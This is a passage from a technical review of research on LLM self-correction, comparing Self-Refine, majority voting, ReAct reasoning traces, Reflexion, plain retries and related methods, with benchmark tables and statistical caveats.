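In five of the six settings, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single chain of thought while using about five or six times as many tokens. Either it changed very few answers or it corrected as many as it spoiled. The vote scored 3.6 to 6.3 points higher in every setting, and three of these differences remained statistically significant after Mirzaei corrected for testing several methods. A limit on response length cut off some MATH-500 solutions, which hurts a single answer more than a vote. The GSM8K results don't have this problem, and they show the same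 pattern.

Mirzaei also tested the models' judgment separately from their ability to revise. Each model wrote eight solutions to a problem and then selected one as most likely to be correct. For the two smaller models, taking the most common answer among the same eight solutions was more accurate by 5.3 to 17.3 points. For the 7B model, the difference was only 1.3 to 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. The gap was smaller mostly because the 7B model chose the majority answer more often. When it chose a different answer and exactly one of the two was right, its choice was right in only 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500, though there were few such cases.

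A small model may never try to correct itself. Mirzaei ran a version of Reflexion in which the model retries only if it judges its own answer to be wrong. The 1.5B model approved its answers to all 300 problems, so it never retried, and the method was equivalent to a single chain of thought. A reader couldn't have seen this from the final scores alone.

These results don't contradict the SAT findings, because a mathematics problem rarely comes with such an explicit check. They also don't cover larger models or open-ended writing. A majority vote isn't available for an essay or a summary, so critique may have fewer competing methods there.

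Small models have trouble explaining their mistakes even when given the correct answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong answers, the reasoning behind them and the correct answers. Each model wrote a short hint that didn't reveal the answer, then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. Telling the models only that they had been wrong and asking again raised it by 2.45 points.

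So the hints added roughly two points at most, if the two averages are comparable. They may not be, because the researchers skipped the plain retry in some settings and, when they ran it, asked for only a final answer, which may have kept the models from reasoning. On the other hand, telling a model that its answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong reveals the right answer. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or invented continuations of the problem.

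Small models can improve much more when a stronger model analyses the task for them. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a general description of a task, including its variables and constraints and a way to solve it, and gave this to smaller models before they revised their answers. Across five tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 11% to 28%, while Self-Refine left it at 11%. The description contains no verdict on the smaller model's answer, but it is still outside help. The result suggests that the smaller model lacked a good method more than a chance to criticise itself.

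## Writing a thought before each tool call

A ReAct thought, unlike a critique, comes before the model decides what to do next. If reasoning in words improves those decisions, removing the thoughts should make the model act worse. It did in 2022 tests, but later tests on other models have given mixed results.

### The loop and its first results

Yao and colleagues treat a thought as an extra kind of action. At step *t*, the model reads the context

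$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where each *a* is an action, such as a search, and each *o* is an observation, such as the search result. Without thoughts, the model picks its next action from a fixed set *A*. ReAct enlarges this set to $A \cup L$, where *L* is everything the model could write in ordinary language. A thought from *L* changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. It only makes the context longer, so it can help only by influencing what the model writes next.

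For HotpotQA, they wrote six solved examples by hand and gave them to PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The model could search for a Wikipedia article and read its first five sentences, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. The researchers cut the same examples down to make the Act and chain-of-thought prompts. They also used FEVER, a dataset of claims that Wikipedia may support, refute or leave open. The scores in percent were:

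| Prompt | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Majority vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote, with ReAct as fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, with majority vote as fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |

The thoughts add 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. On 500 questions, the number Gou and colleagues used, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Yao and colleagues think the thoughts help most in putting together the final answer, which happens after the last search, so part of the gain may not come from choosing better searches.

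The combinations of ReAct and voting did best, and they use fixed rules rather than a written assessment to determine when to search. In one, the model votes among several chains of thought and switches to ReAct if fewer than half agree on an answer. In the other, it starts with ReAct and switches to voting if it has no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. The better combination on each benchmark beat voting alone by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 on FEVER.

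To see how ReAct and chain of thought went wrong on HotpotQA, the researchers labelled 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each. The wrong ones divided as follows:

| Cause of the failure | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 47% | 16% |
| Empty or useless search result | 23% | – |
| Hallucinated facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Acceptable answer that doesn't match the reference | 29% | 28% |

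Both methods failed on a little over 70% of the questions, so these shares are fairly comparable. ReAct replaced invented facts with faulty reasoning and bad searches, and was slightly less accurate. In one common reasoning error, the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, which Yao and colleagues suspect was due to greedy decoding. They didn't label Act's failures, so the drop in hallucination could be due entirely to the search tool and not to the thoughts.

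Smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, did worse with the ReAct prompt than with direct answers, chain of thought or Act. After training on 3,000 successful runs, they did best with ReAct. So a model may need training on the format before writing thoughts improves its results.

### Household chores and shopping

The thoughts made a bigger difference in tasks with many actions. One was ALFWorld, a text game in which the model carries out household chores, such as finding a spray bottle and putting it on the toilet. A game can have more than 50 locations, and the model sees what is in each one only when it gets there. In this game, the model could choose when to write a thought instead of having to write one before every action.

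Yao and colleagues tested six sets of examples on 134 games. The best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of the games and the worst in 48%, while the best Act prompt succeeded in 45%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, adding thoughts raised the share of fully correct purchases from 30.1% to 40.0%.

They also tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered. In one version, the model's thoughts could cover only the current state of the game and what remained to be done, not how to break the goal into steps or where an object was likely to be. With the best prompt of this kind, the model succeeded in 53% of games, so most of the advantage over Act disappeared even though the model still wrote thoughts.

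### Moving and replacing the thoughts

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) questioned this result in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They edited the solved examples in the ALFWorld prompts and measured how newer models responded. The models copied the style of thought in the examples, so the edits also changed what the models wrote during the game.

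The edits to the thoughts were:

- **Moved to the start.** All the thoughts in an example become one plan before the first action. A second version also replaces named objects and places with phrases such as "the object".
- **Hindsight.** The examples no longer point to the next step. They show two failed actions and the game's reply, "Nothing happens", with or without a thought explaining the failure.
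- **Reversed order.** The sentences within each thought swap places.
- **Placebo.** Each thought becomes a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step.

The researchers also changed the examples themselves, for instance by using synonyms for objects or showing a different type of chore. In an expanded version, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, added the Act prompt as a baseline. The success rates in percent were:

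| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act, no thoughts | 34.3 | 44 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Moved to the start, names removed | 41 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Hindsight, failures only | 43.3 | 47 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Hindsight with explanations | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
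| Reversed order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50 |
| Both examples from another type of chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Bhambri and colleagues reason that if the content of the thoughts guided the actions, hindsight thoughts should lower the score and placebo thoughts should lower it drastically. But GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 did at least as well with either kind, while every model scored below 7% when the examples showed a different chore. They conclude that ReAct works because the examples closely resemble the task, and that the models mostly copy them.

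One of their transcripts shows how a thought can do harm. The task is to put a pencil on a shelf. The model finds the pencil, then writes that shelf 1 is empty, "so I need to find another shelf". It rejects shelf 2 because it has a mug on it, and eventually fails. When the model instead puts its thoughts into a single plan at the start, it completes the task.

### How far the inference goes

The results for Claude Opus don't fit the claim that content is irrelevant. Its success rate fell from 56.6% (34 of 60 games) to 30% (18 of 60) with placebo thoughts, a drop of about three standard errors if we treat the runs as independent. Removing the names from the plan at the start lowered the scores of all four models by 3.4 to 13.4 points. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that specific guidance is more useful, which is hard to reconcile with their broader conclusion.

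GPT-4 succeeded in 70% of games without thoughts and 26.7% with them, a gap far too large to be luck. This is evidence against ReAct, but it doesn't show that thoughts have no effect. ReAct's thoughts seem to have made GPT-4 much worse at the games, and a placebo may have done better only because it was less misleading.

A model that writes its thoughts only at the start still reasons in words before it acts. Three of the four models did better this way than with no thoughts, and GPT-3.5-Instruct gained 17.9 points over Act. So for these models, the evidence is stronger against pausing to think between actions than against thinking first.

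Many of the smaller differences are uncertain. GPT-4 and Claude Opus played only 60 games per condition, which gives a 95% interval of about ±12 points around a score of 40%. Bhambri and colleagues report ±9.6, which is the figure for 100 games. The ReAct score for GPT-3.5-Instruct also rose from 44.7% in the 2024 paper to 50.7% in 2025. Hindsight looks neutral or slightly helpful for this model compared with the older score, but slightly harmful compared with the newer one.

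The collapse with unrelated examples may partly reflect missing commands. The examples show which commands the game accepts, and a model asked to heat something might see only examples of putting things away. But missing commands can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate at putting an object somewhere fell from 18% to 0% when the examples showed heating one, even though heating includes putting the object in a microwave.

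Some models couldn't be compared. GPT-4o scored zero in every condition because it added explanations that the game couldn't read as commands. On WebShop, no model got above 8% with any prompt, so there was little room for thoughts to make a difference. The evidence therefore comes mostly from one household game and four models that are now several generations old.

### Seeing the result of each action

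Models that think between actions often also see the results of those actions, so it's easy to credit one with the effect of the other. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a simulated kitchen. On tasks without cooking times, GPT-4o succeeded in 47% of attempts with ReAct and 14% when it wrote the whole plan in advance. Both methods included reasoning before each action, but only ReAct showed the model the state of the kitchen after every step. Verma and colleagues moved the thoughts to the start while still showing the model the results of its actions, and the GPT models improved.

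The advantage in the kitchen was also limited to the strongest model. GPT-4o-mini scored 11% with ReAct and 10% with the advance plan, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0% with ReAct and 13% with the plan. Gemini often followed the goal from the solved example instead of its own, which broadly fits Bhambri and colleagues' account.

### Newer agents

Written thoughts helped but were expensive in an experiment on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system that runs code to check its solutions. Removing one component's private scratchpad lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.5% to 51.75%. It also cut the cost by 32%, or about 24% per solved puzzle. Without the scratchpad, the system still solved far more puzzles than a single chain of thought, which solved 30%.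 The experiment doesn't show whether the scratchpad helps because of what the model writes there or because the model gets more tokens to work with.

Forcing a model to think before every step seems less useful when the model is talking to a customer or other user. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, a "think" tool that only adds a private note to their context. Making the models use it before each step didn't consistently improve their results.

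Thinking first can also stop a model from using a tool that it needs. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes three ways this happened:

- The model worked out a calculation in its head and got it wrong, when without thinking it would have run code.
- The model became convinced of an answer to part of the question and searched for confirmation, when a neutral query would have found the right answer at once.
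- The model decided that an online document was out of reach and gave up before searching for it.

These are selected cases, but *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found a similar effect on a larger scale. With one prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model made about 1,240 tool calls over the test and got 77.8% of the answers right. When it had to reason before acting, it made no calls and its accuracy fell to 56.0%. For Qwen3-4B, reasoning first halved the number of calls, from about 2,000 to 940, and raised accuracy from 76.1% to 83.5%. The same instruction can therefore cut necessary calls as well as wasteful ones, depending on the model. Counting tool calls with and without the thoughts would be an easy way to find out which is happening.

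Models trained to reason between tool calls may depend more on their thoughts. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), written by the models' developers, reports better results when the model can still read its reasoning from earlier turns, especially in long searches and software engineering. But in the kitchen experiment, GPT-4o did better when its context kept only the reasoning and action from the previous step. Old thoughts are probably worth keeping when they record findings the model would otherwise lose, and less so when each new observation describes the whole situation.

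*PRIOR* (2026) provides more direct evidence that content matters, at least in training. The researchers trained models on demonstrations of tool use, then with reinforcement learning. Cutting intermediate reasoning steps from the demonstrations lowered final accuracy, even when the total amount of reasoning before tool calls was about the same. This controls for length better than the ALFWorld placebo, but it shows what a model learns from training on good reasoning and leaves open whether the trained model has to write out its own reasoning each time.

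### Reasoning that the model doesn't write

Removing written thoughts used to be a reasonable way to remove most of the reasoning, but this is less true of current models. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that OpenAI's models reason better without a written chain of thought as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture also help. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction.

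Some models also can't run without reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared its high and low reasoning settings. Even on the low setting, the model produced about 200 tokens of reasoning per step.

If a current model does just as well without written thoughts, the thoughts may have been useless, or the model may have done the same reasoning silently. Leaving them out saves tokens in both cases, so the difference matters mainly to people who read the thoughts to find out why the model made a particular tool call.

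## Reflecting on a failure or simply trying again

ReAct carries nothing over from one attempt to the next. In Reflexion, a 2023 method by Shinn and colleagues, a model that fails a task writes a reflection on the failure and tries again with that reflection in its prompt. It keeps at most three reflections and its parameters don't change, so anything it learns from failed attempts has to fit into those few sentences.

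In one example from ALFWorld, the task is to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The model finds both on desk 1, picks up the mug, walks to desk 2 and tries to use a lamp that isn't there. In its reflection, the model blames the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp first, and notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes to desk 1, picks up the mug first, as before, and turns on the lamp. The diagnosis was doubtful and the model didn't really follow it, but it only needed the note about the lamp's location.

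### The original results

Shinn and colleagues reported that Reflexion improved accuracy by 20% on 100 HotpotQA questions. With ReAct as the agent, GPT-4 went from 39% to 51% and text-davinci-003 from 30% to 55%. In this oracle setting, a run ended once the model answered correctly, so Reflexion could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. The model kept retrying the other questions until it had failed three times in a row.

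Reflexion compared reflecting on a failure with simply retrying. Without reflections, neither ReAct nor chain of thought ever solved a question that it had failed the first time, even though the answers were sampled with some randomness. This would mean that the reflections caused the whole gain. But zero is a strange result, because exact-match scoring depends so much on wording that a few answers should have become right by luck. Later experiments also found that plain retries fix quite a lot of failures.

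In another comparison, the model could read the full record of its last attempt but wrote no reflection. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by a further 8 points, or eight more correct answers.

Their programming experiment comes close to the four conditions needed to separate a critique from a tool. GPT-4 wrote programs for 50 hard problems in the language Rust, and the tool feedback came from running tests that the model had also written. The percentages solved were:

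| | No test results | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 60 (a single attempt) | 60 |
| Reflection | 52 | 68 |

Test results alone gave no improvement over a single attempt. Reflection alone made things worse, apparently because the model couldn't tell when a program already worked and kept editing it. Only the combination helped. This is some of the most direct early evidence that written reflection adds something to tool feedback, but the 8-point difference amounts to four problems, and the top-left cell of the table shows a single attempt rather than a plain retry.

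### Six attempts with and without reflections

Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter comparison in *VRL-Bench*, using two sets of web tasks. WebShop, the simulated shopping site, provided 100 shopping requests. MiniWoB, a collection of small tasks such as logging in or booking a flight, provided ten cases for each of 64 kinds of task. Three models had up to six attempts at each case and stopped at the first success.

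All methods shared the same first attempt, so none could start with better luck. If it failed, the plain retry began again with no text from the failure, while the other methods each added their own kind of advice. Besides Reflexion, the researchers adapted Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps rewriting a sheet of advice, and ACE, which only adds entries to a list. They also tested VEX², a method of their own. The percentages solved were:

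| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano, WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX, WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano, MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX, MiniWoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 39 | 28 | 33 | 75.5 | 61.7 | 62.3 |
| Plain retry | 45 | 39 | 50 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Reflexion | 51 | 55 | 46 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 46 | 45 | 39 | 85.8 | 81.6 | 79.2 |
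| ACE | 59 | 50 | 45 | 89.4 | 84.5 | 82.7 |
| VEX² | 61 | 56 | 58 | 93.9 | 87.0 | 84.1 |

On WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano, Reflexion beat plain retry by 16 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 25. It solved 19 requests that plain retry didn't, and failed on three that plain retry solved. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, Reflexion trailed by 4 points, but the interval was −12 to 4, so the difference could be due to chance.

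Bai and colleagues emphasise that each of the three older methods helps in some settings and hurts in others. The scores show this pattern, but for Reflexion the intervals support one clear gain and no clear loss. The evidence of harm is stronger for Dynamic Cheatsheet, which scores 11 points below plain retry with GLM-4.7-FlashX on WebShop (interval −19 to −3).

Differences on MiniWoB are smaller, partly because retrying alone solves more than four in five cases. Each attempt also uses a new instance of the same kind of task, so a useful reflection has to contain advice about the method. Recording where something was, which helped with the desk lamp, doesn't help here.

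The clear win on WebShop is a little surprising, since Shinn and colleagues found no benefit there in 2023. They stopped after four attempts and concluded that Reflexion couldn't handle tasks that need a lot of exploration. The newer model may write better reflections.

Bai and colleagues gave every method the same number of attempts but not the same number of tokens. With GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, Reflexion used about 78,500 tokens per request and plain retry about 21,700. Plain retry could have made about 15 attempts with as many tokens as Reflexion used, but nobody tested whether the extra attempts would have closed the gap.

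The reported averages also imply that the model took about 6.2 actions per attempt with Reflexion and 3.6 without it. So reflections may help partly by getting the model to look around more before buying. But longer attempts aren't essential, since VEX² did about as well as Reflexion with 3.9 actions per attempt.

### Hiding the reflections some of the time

Bai and colleagues also returned to the two tasks on which Reflexion had made its name. An agent based on GPT-4o-mini had five attempts at each of 100 HotpotQA questions, again stopping as soon as its answer was right. The percentages solved so far after each attempt were:

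| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 36 | 42 | 44 | 47 | 50 |
| Reflections always shown | 36 | 43 | 46 | 48 | 49 |

Plain retries recovered 14 questions, whereas the 2023 experiment had reported none. Reflection led by a point or two partway through but finished a point behind. The interval for the final difference runs from −5 to 3 points, so the result is best treated as a tie. The two methods also solved almost the same questions, with two solved only by reflection and three only by retrying.

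In the intermediate conditions, the model still wrote a reflection after every failure, but the software hid its reflections from some of the later attempts at random. On 134 ALFWorld games with six attempts each, the results were:

| Chance of hiding the reflections | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Never hidden | 76.1% |
| 25% | 81.3% |
| 50% | 77.6% |
| 75% | 76.1% |
| No reflections at all | 74.6% |

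Hiding the reflections a quarter of the time worked best. With reflections always shown, the agent reached 76.1% by the third attempt and solved nothing more in the remaining three. These results suggest that reflections can stop helping after a few attempts, and that an occasional attempt without them helps the agent make progress again.

However, the advantage over always showing them is 5.2 points, with an interval of −3.7 to 14.2, and the same setting did worst on HotpotQA, at 45%. The clearest difference is from plain retry, which the 25% condition beat by 7.1 points (interval 0.9 to 13.3) when averaged over all six attempts. It therefore solved games sooner, though it may not have solved more of them in the end.

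The five conditions also solved different games. Of the 58 games that failed on the first attempt, the best condition recovered 33, and the five together recovered 49. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that reflecting and starting again suit different failures. They may be right, but five runs of any single condition would also have recovered more games than one run.

### How a wrong diagnosis limits later attempts

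A failed attempt usually has several possible explanations. When the model writes a reflection, it picks one, and every later attempt starts from that text. If the explanation is wrong, the model may spend all its remaining attempts fixing the wrong thing. A model that simply tries again isn't tied to one explanation, so it can find a different approach by chance.

In one WebShop case from Bai and colleagues, the model's first purchase fails both with and without Reflexion. With Reflexion, the model carries its account of the failure forward and still has not succeeded after six attempts. Without it, the model happens to choose a different product and succeeds on the second attempt.

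In another case, the model buys a kosher sea salt and the purchase gets half marks, which counts as a failure. With Reflexion, the model then opens and buys the same salt on all five remaining attempts. The salt was probably the wrong product, and one sentence saying so would have been more useful than five rounds of reflection. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports similar repetition on an open-ended writing task, where 85% of retries after reflection fell into the same category of failure as the original attempt.

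But retrying can be just as repetitive. In the experiment with hidden reflections, about 38% of later ALFWorld attempts without visible reflections exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions, compared with 11% of those with visible reflections. On HotpotQA, the shares were 20% and 5%. None of these repeats succeeded.

So reflections do make the model change what it does, but most changed attempts also fail. Only about 20% succeeded on ALFWorld and 6% on HotpotQA. Simply retrying did about as well as reflecting on HotpotQA, even though it wasted more attempts on repeats, which suggests that a changed attempt was at least as likely to succeed without a reflection as with one. More randomness in the sampling might be an easy way to waste fewer retries. Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, found that it raised the success of repeated chains of thought on the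 Game of 24.

### Spreading the attempts over several diagnoses

VEX² is meant to stop the model from betting everything on one diagnosis. After each failure, the model sees the actions and results of all the failed attempts and the number of attempts left. It then writes a plan with four parts:

- the evidence from the failed attempts;
- several strategies that might work;
- a number of attempts for each strategy, adding up to the number left;
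- guidance for the next attempt.

The agent reads the whole plan before it starts again, and the model writes a new one if that attempt fails too.

In one WebShop case, the task is to buy a foundation in the shade MN4. The first purchase has the right shade but fails. With VEX², the model keeps the shade and allocates three of its five remaining attempts to a different product for sensitive skin, two to rechecking the first product's options, and none to repeating the purchase. It succeeds on the next attempt. With Reflexion, the model tries another product without MN4, then returns to the first one and buys it four more times.

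These cases come from a search for examples in which VEX² wins, but VEX² also scored higher overall than plain retry in all six settings, by 8 to 17 points on WebShop and 1.6 to 6.6 on MiniWoB. Only the two intervals for GLM-4.7-FlashX include zero. The comparison with Reflexion is more mixed. On WebShop, VEX² leads by 10 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 12 with GLM-4.7-FlashX, but by only one with GPT-5.4 nano, where Reflexion already worked well. VEX² used fewer tokens than Reflexion on WebShop and more than twice as many on MiniWoB.

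It isn't clear which part of VEX² produces the benefit. The software doesn't enforce the allocation, so in practice the agent reads one long piece of advice, which lists several alternatives and usually recommends against repeating the failed purchase. A Reflexion prompt with an added instruction to propose something different might provide part of the same benefit, but Bai and colleagues didn't test one.

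### What the success signal contributes

In all these experiments, something announces when an attempt has succeeded. This makes retrying look much stronger than it would be in ordinary question answering. Suppose that each attempt has an independent chance *p* of being right. If the run stops at the first success, the chance of solving the task within *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of being right, there is about a 74% chance that at least one of six is right. Without a signal showing which one, a user who takes the last answer has a 20% chance of being right, the same as if the model had answered once.

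A program can check whether an expression equals 24, but nobody has the correct HotpotQA answer while the model is working. Someone who needs that answer therefore can't get the 50% that plain retry reached on HotpotQA. Potamitis and Arora name this as the main limitation of their results, in which repeated chains of thought gave more for the money than Reflexion on puzzles, programs and HotpotQA. A majority vote is the usual substitute for checking against the correct answer, but it recovers only part of the benefit, as ChatGPT's HotpotQA scores in the CRITIC experiments showed.

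Reflexion depends on the signal just as much, since the signal also determines when the model reflects and when it stops. In Shinn and colleagues' programming experiments, the signal was imperfect because the model wrote its own tests. If a wrong program passed them, the run ended and the model had no chance to correct it. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, only 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% were wrong, and the score fell from 80% to 77%.

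In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) had nine models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and then retry only the ones they had got wrong. Every model's score improved significantly when it was told only that its answer had been wrong. Significance was easy to reach, because retrying only wrong answers could not lower a score. Under the paper's formula, 11 corrected answers out of 1,000 would be enough for the reported significance level. More detailed reflections improved scores further, but the models wrote them while they could see the correct answer. The software then removed the answer but left the explanation leading to it.

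A harder test is whether a model does better than guessing once its wrong answer is ruled out. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested five models on mathematics questions with four options, where a random choice among the other three would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%. GPT-4o corrected 33%, about the same as chance, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 corrected about 17%, roughly half the chance rate.

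Even so, the signal raised accuracy for all five models, by 1 to 7 points compared with revising without it. Much of that gain came from telling the models when an answer was right, since they then kept it at least 97% of the time. Without any signal, revising was about as good as sampling a new answer. So a tool that only confirms right answers could be useful even if the model is poor at fixing answers it is told are wrong.

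### Training recovery into the model

Reflexion relies on a model's existing ability to work out why it failed. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains that ability, using Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

The researchers built 557 simulated tool services and replaced about a fifth of the tool results with realistic errors. Another model compared successful and failed runs of the same task and extracted 1,170 rules for recovering from failures. Qwen3-8B then attempted tasks with the relevant rule in its prompt. The researchers deleted the rule from the successful attempts and trained Qwen3-8B on them, so that it had to learn to recover without the reminder. A final stage of reinforcement learning exposed it to more faulty tools.

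The average scores were:

| Method | Five tool-use benchmarks | VitaBench, the hardest of the five | Benchmark with faulty tools and confusing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 40.2 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| Reflexion | 44.7 | 6.8 | 13.7 |
| Agent-Reflex | 58.6 | 17.5 | 29.1 |

Prompted reflection helped on four of the five tool-use benchmarks but lowered the score on VitaBench, whose tasks involve long sequences of orders and bookings. Dong and colleagues suggest this happens when a tool returns a result that looks fine but is wrong. Nothing in the prompt then contradicts the failed plan, so the model's critique tends to repeat it.

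The comparison with Reflexion overstates what training in recovery adds, because Agent-Reflex also had a lot of practice with tools. Agent-World, a version of the same model trained on simulated tools without this focus on recovery, scored 53.6, so ordinary tool training could account for about nine of the 14 points between Reflexion and Agent-Reflex. The recovery data does seem to matter, since removing the examples in which the model continues from its own mistake lowered the two parts of the faulty-tools score from 45.9 to 41.3 and from 12.3 to 8.9. None of the comparisons includes a plain retry.

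Two related methods train models to reflect. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) rewards a model for a reflection when its next attempt passes an outside check. In *ReGRPO*, Zhang and Shou (2026) have the model state the type of error, the evidence for it and a plan to fix it. They penalise length to discourage needless reflection. Both methods still need a success signal during training, but the trained ReGRPO agent reflects only when a tool visibly fails, for example by returning no text from an image.

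Some failures call for a simple retry rather than reflection. Dong and colleagues sorted 24,510 error messages from real tool-use tests and found that roughly half described problems that may pass with time, such as an unavailable server, a timeout or a rate limit. Waiting and sending the same request again makes sense for these, provided the first request didn't already go through. Another 39% or so involved missing permissions, missing resources or invalid arguments, and repeating those requests unchanged will usually fail again.

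## Whether models use the feedback they are given

CRITIC depends on models writing better answers when they are given good feedback. When a revision fails, the feedback may have been wrong, as many reflections on failed attempts are, or the model may have failed to act on good feedback. Telling which happened requires feedback of known quality.

### Exact feedback on writing tasks

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing tasks that a short program can check completely. They used 480 cases from each of three families:

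- **Exact length.** The text must have a given number of words, from 10 to 500, and include several given words or phrases.
- **Lexical.** Given words must appear somewhere in the text, at set positions or at the ends of sentences.
- **Compositional.** The text must have a set number of sentences and either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within length limits.

After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. The same program decided whether the text passed, so the feedback was always correct and complete. As with Reflexion, a run ended at the first success. The table shows the pass rates for eight of the models. The first column averages the published first-draft scores for the three families.

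| Model | First drafts, average | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 51.6 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.1 | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
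| Qwen3.7 Plus | 47.4 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33.5 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.3 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The two best models solved nearly everything. Qwen3 1.7B had the lowest average of the 19 models, and eight rounds of perfect feedback raised its score by only about one point. Size doesn't explain the differences well, since Llama 3.1 8B scored far higher than Qwen3 32B. The Qwen3 models ran with their thinking mode turned off, which may have lowered their scores.

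The exact-length tasks are the most informative about feedback because hardly any first draft passes. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 5.2% of them at first and 99.6% after eight revisions. Jiang, Liu and colleagues didn't test plain retries, but we can estimate how far retrying would go. If the model wrote nine independent drafts for each case, the share of cases with at least one success would be no more than

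$$1-(1-0.052)^9 \approx 0.38$$

So the best models do use the reports. But counting words is an unusual skill, and a model that does it badly might still be good at correcting a fact or a line of code.

### How a length correction goes wrong

Let $W(y_t)$ be the number of words in draft $y_t$ and *N* the target. The error $d_t$ and the change $a_t$ that the model makes are

$$d_t = W(y_t) - N, \qquad a_t = W(y_{t+1}) - W(y_t)$$

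and the next error is

$$d_{t+1} = d_t + a_t$$

Suppose the target is 100 words and the draft has 112. The error is +12, and the feedback tells the model to cut 12 words. If the model cuts 20, the new error is 12 − 20 = −8. It has cut too much, but the draft is closer to the target, and the next feedback will be to add eight words. If the model cuts 30, the error becomes −18, which is worse than before even though the edit went in the right direction. If it only rephrases a few sentences, the length may not change, and it will get the same feedback again.

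The researchers gave ten models the same texts and asked them to lengthen or shorten each one by 1 to 50 words. The instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction in 90.1% of its edits. The instruction-trained version of Qwen3 8B did so in 47.4% of its edits and left the word count unchanged in 49.8%.

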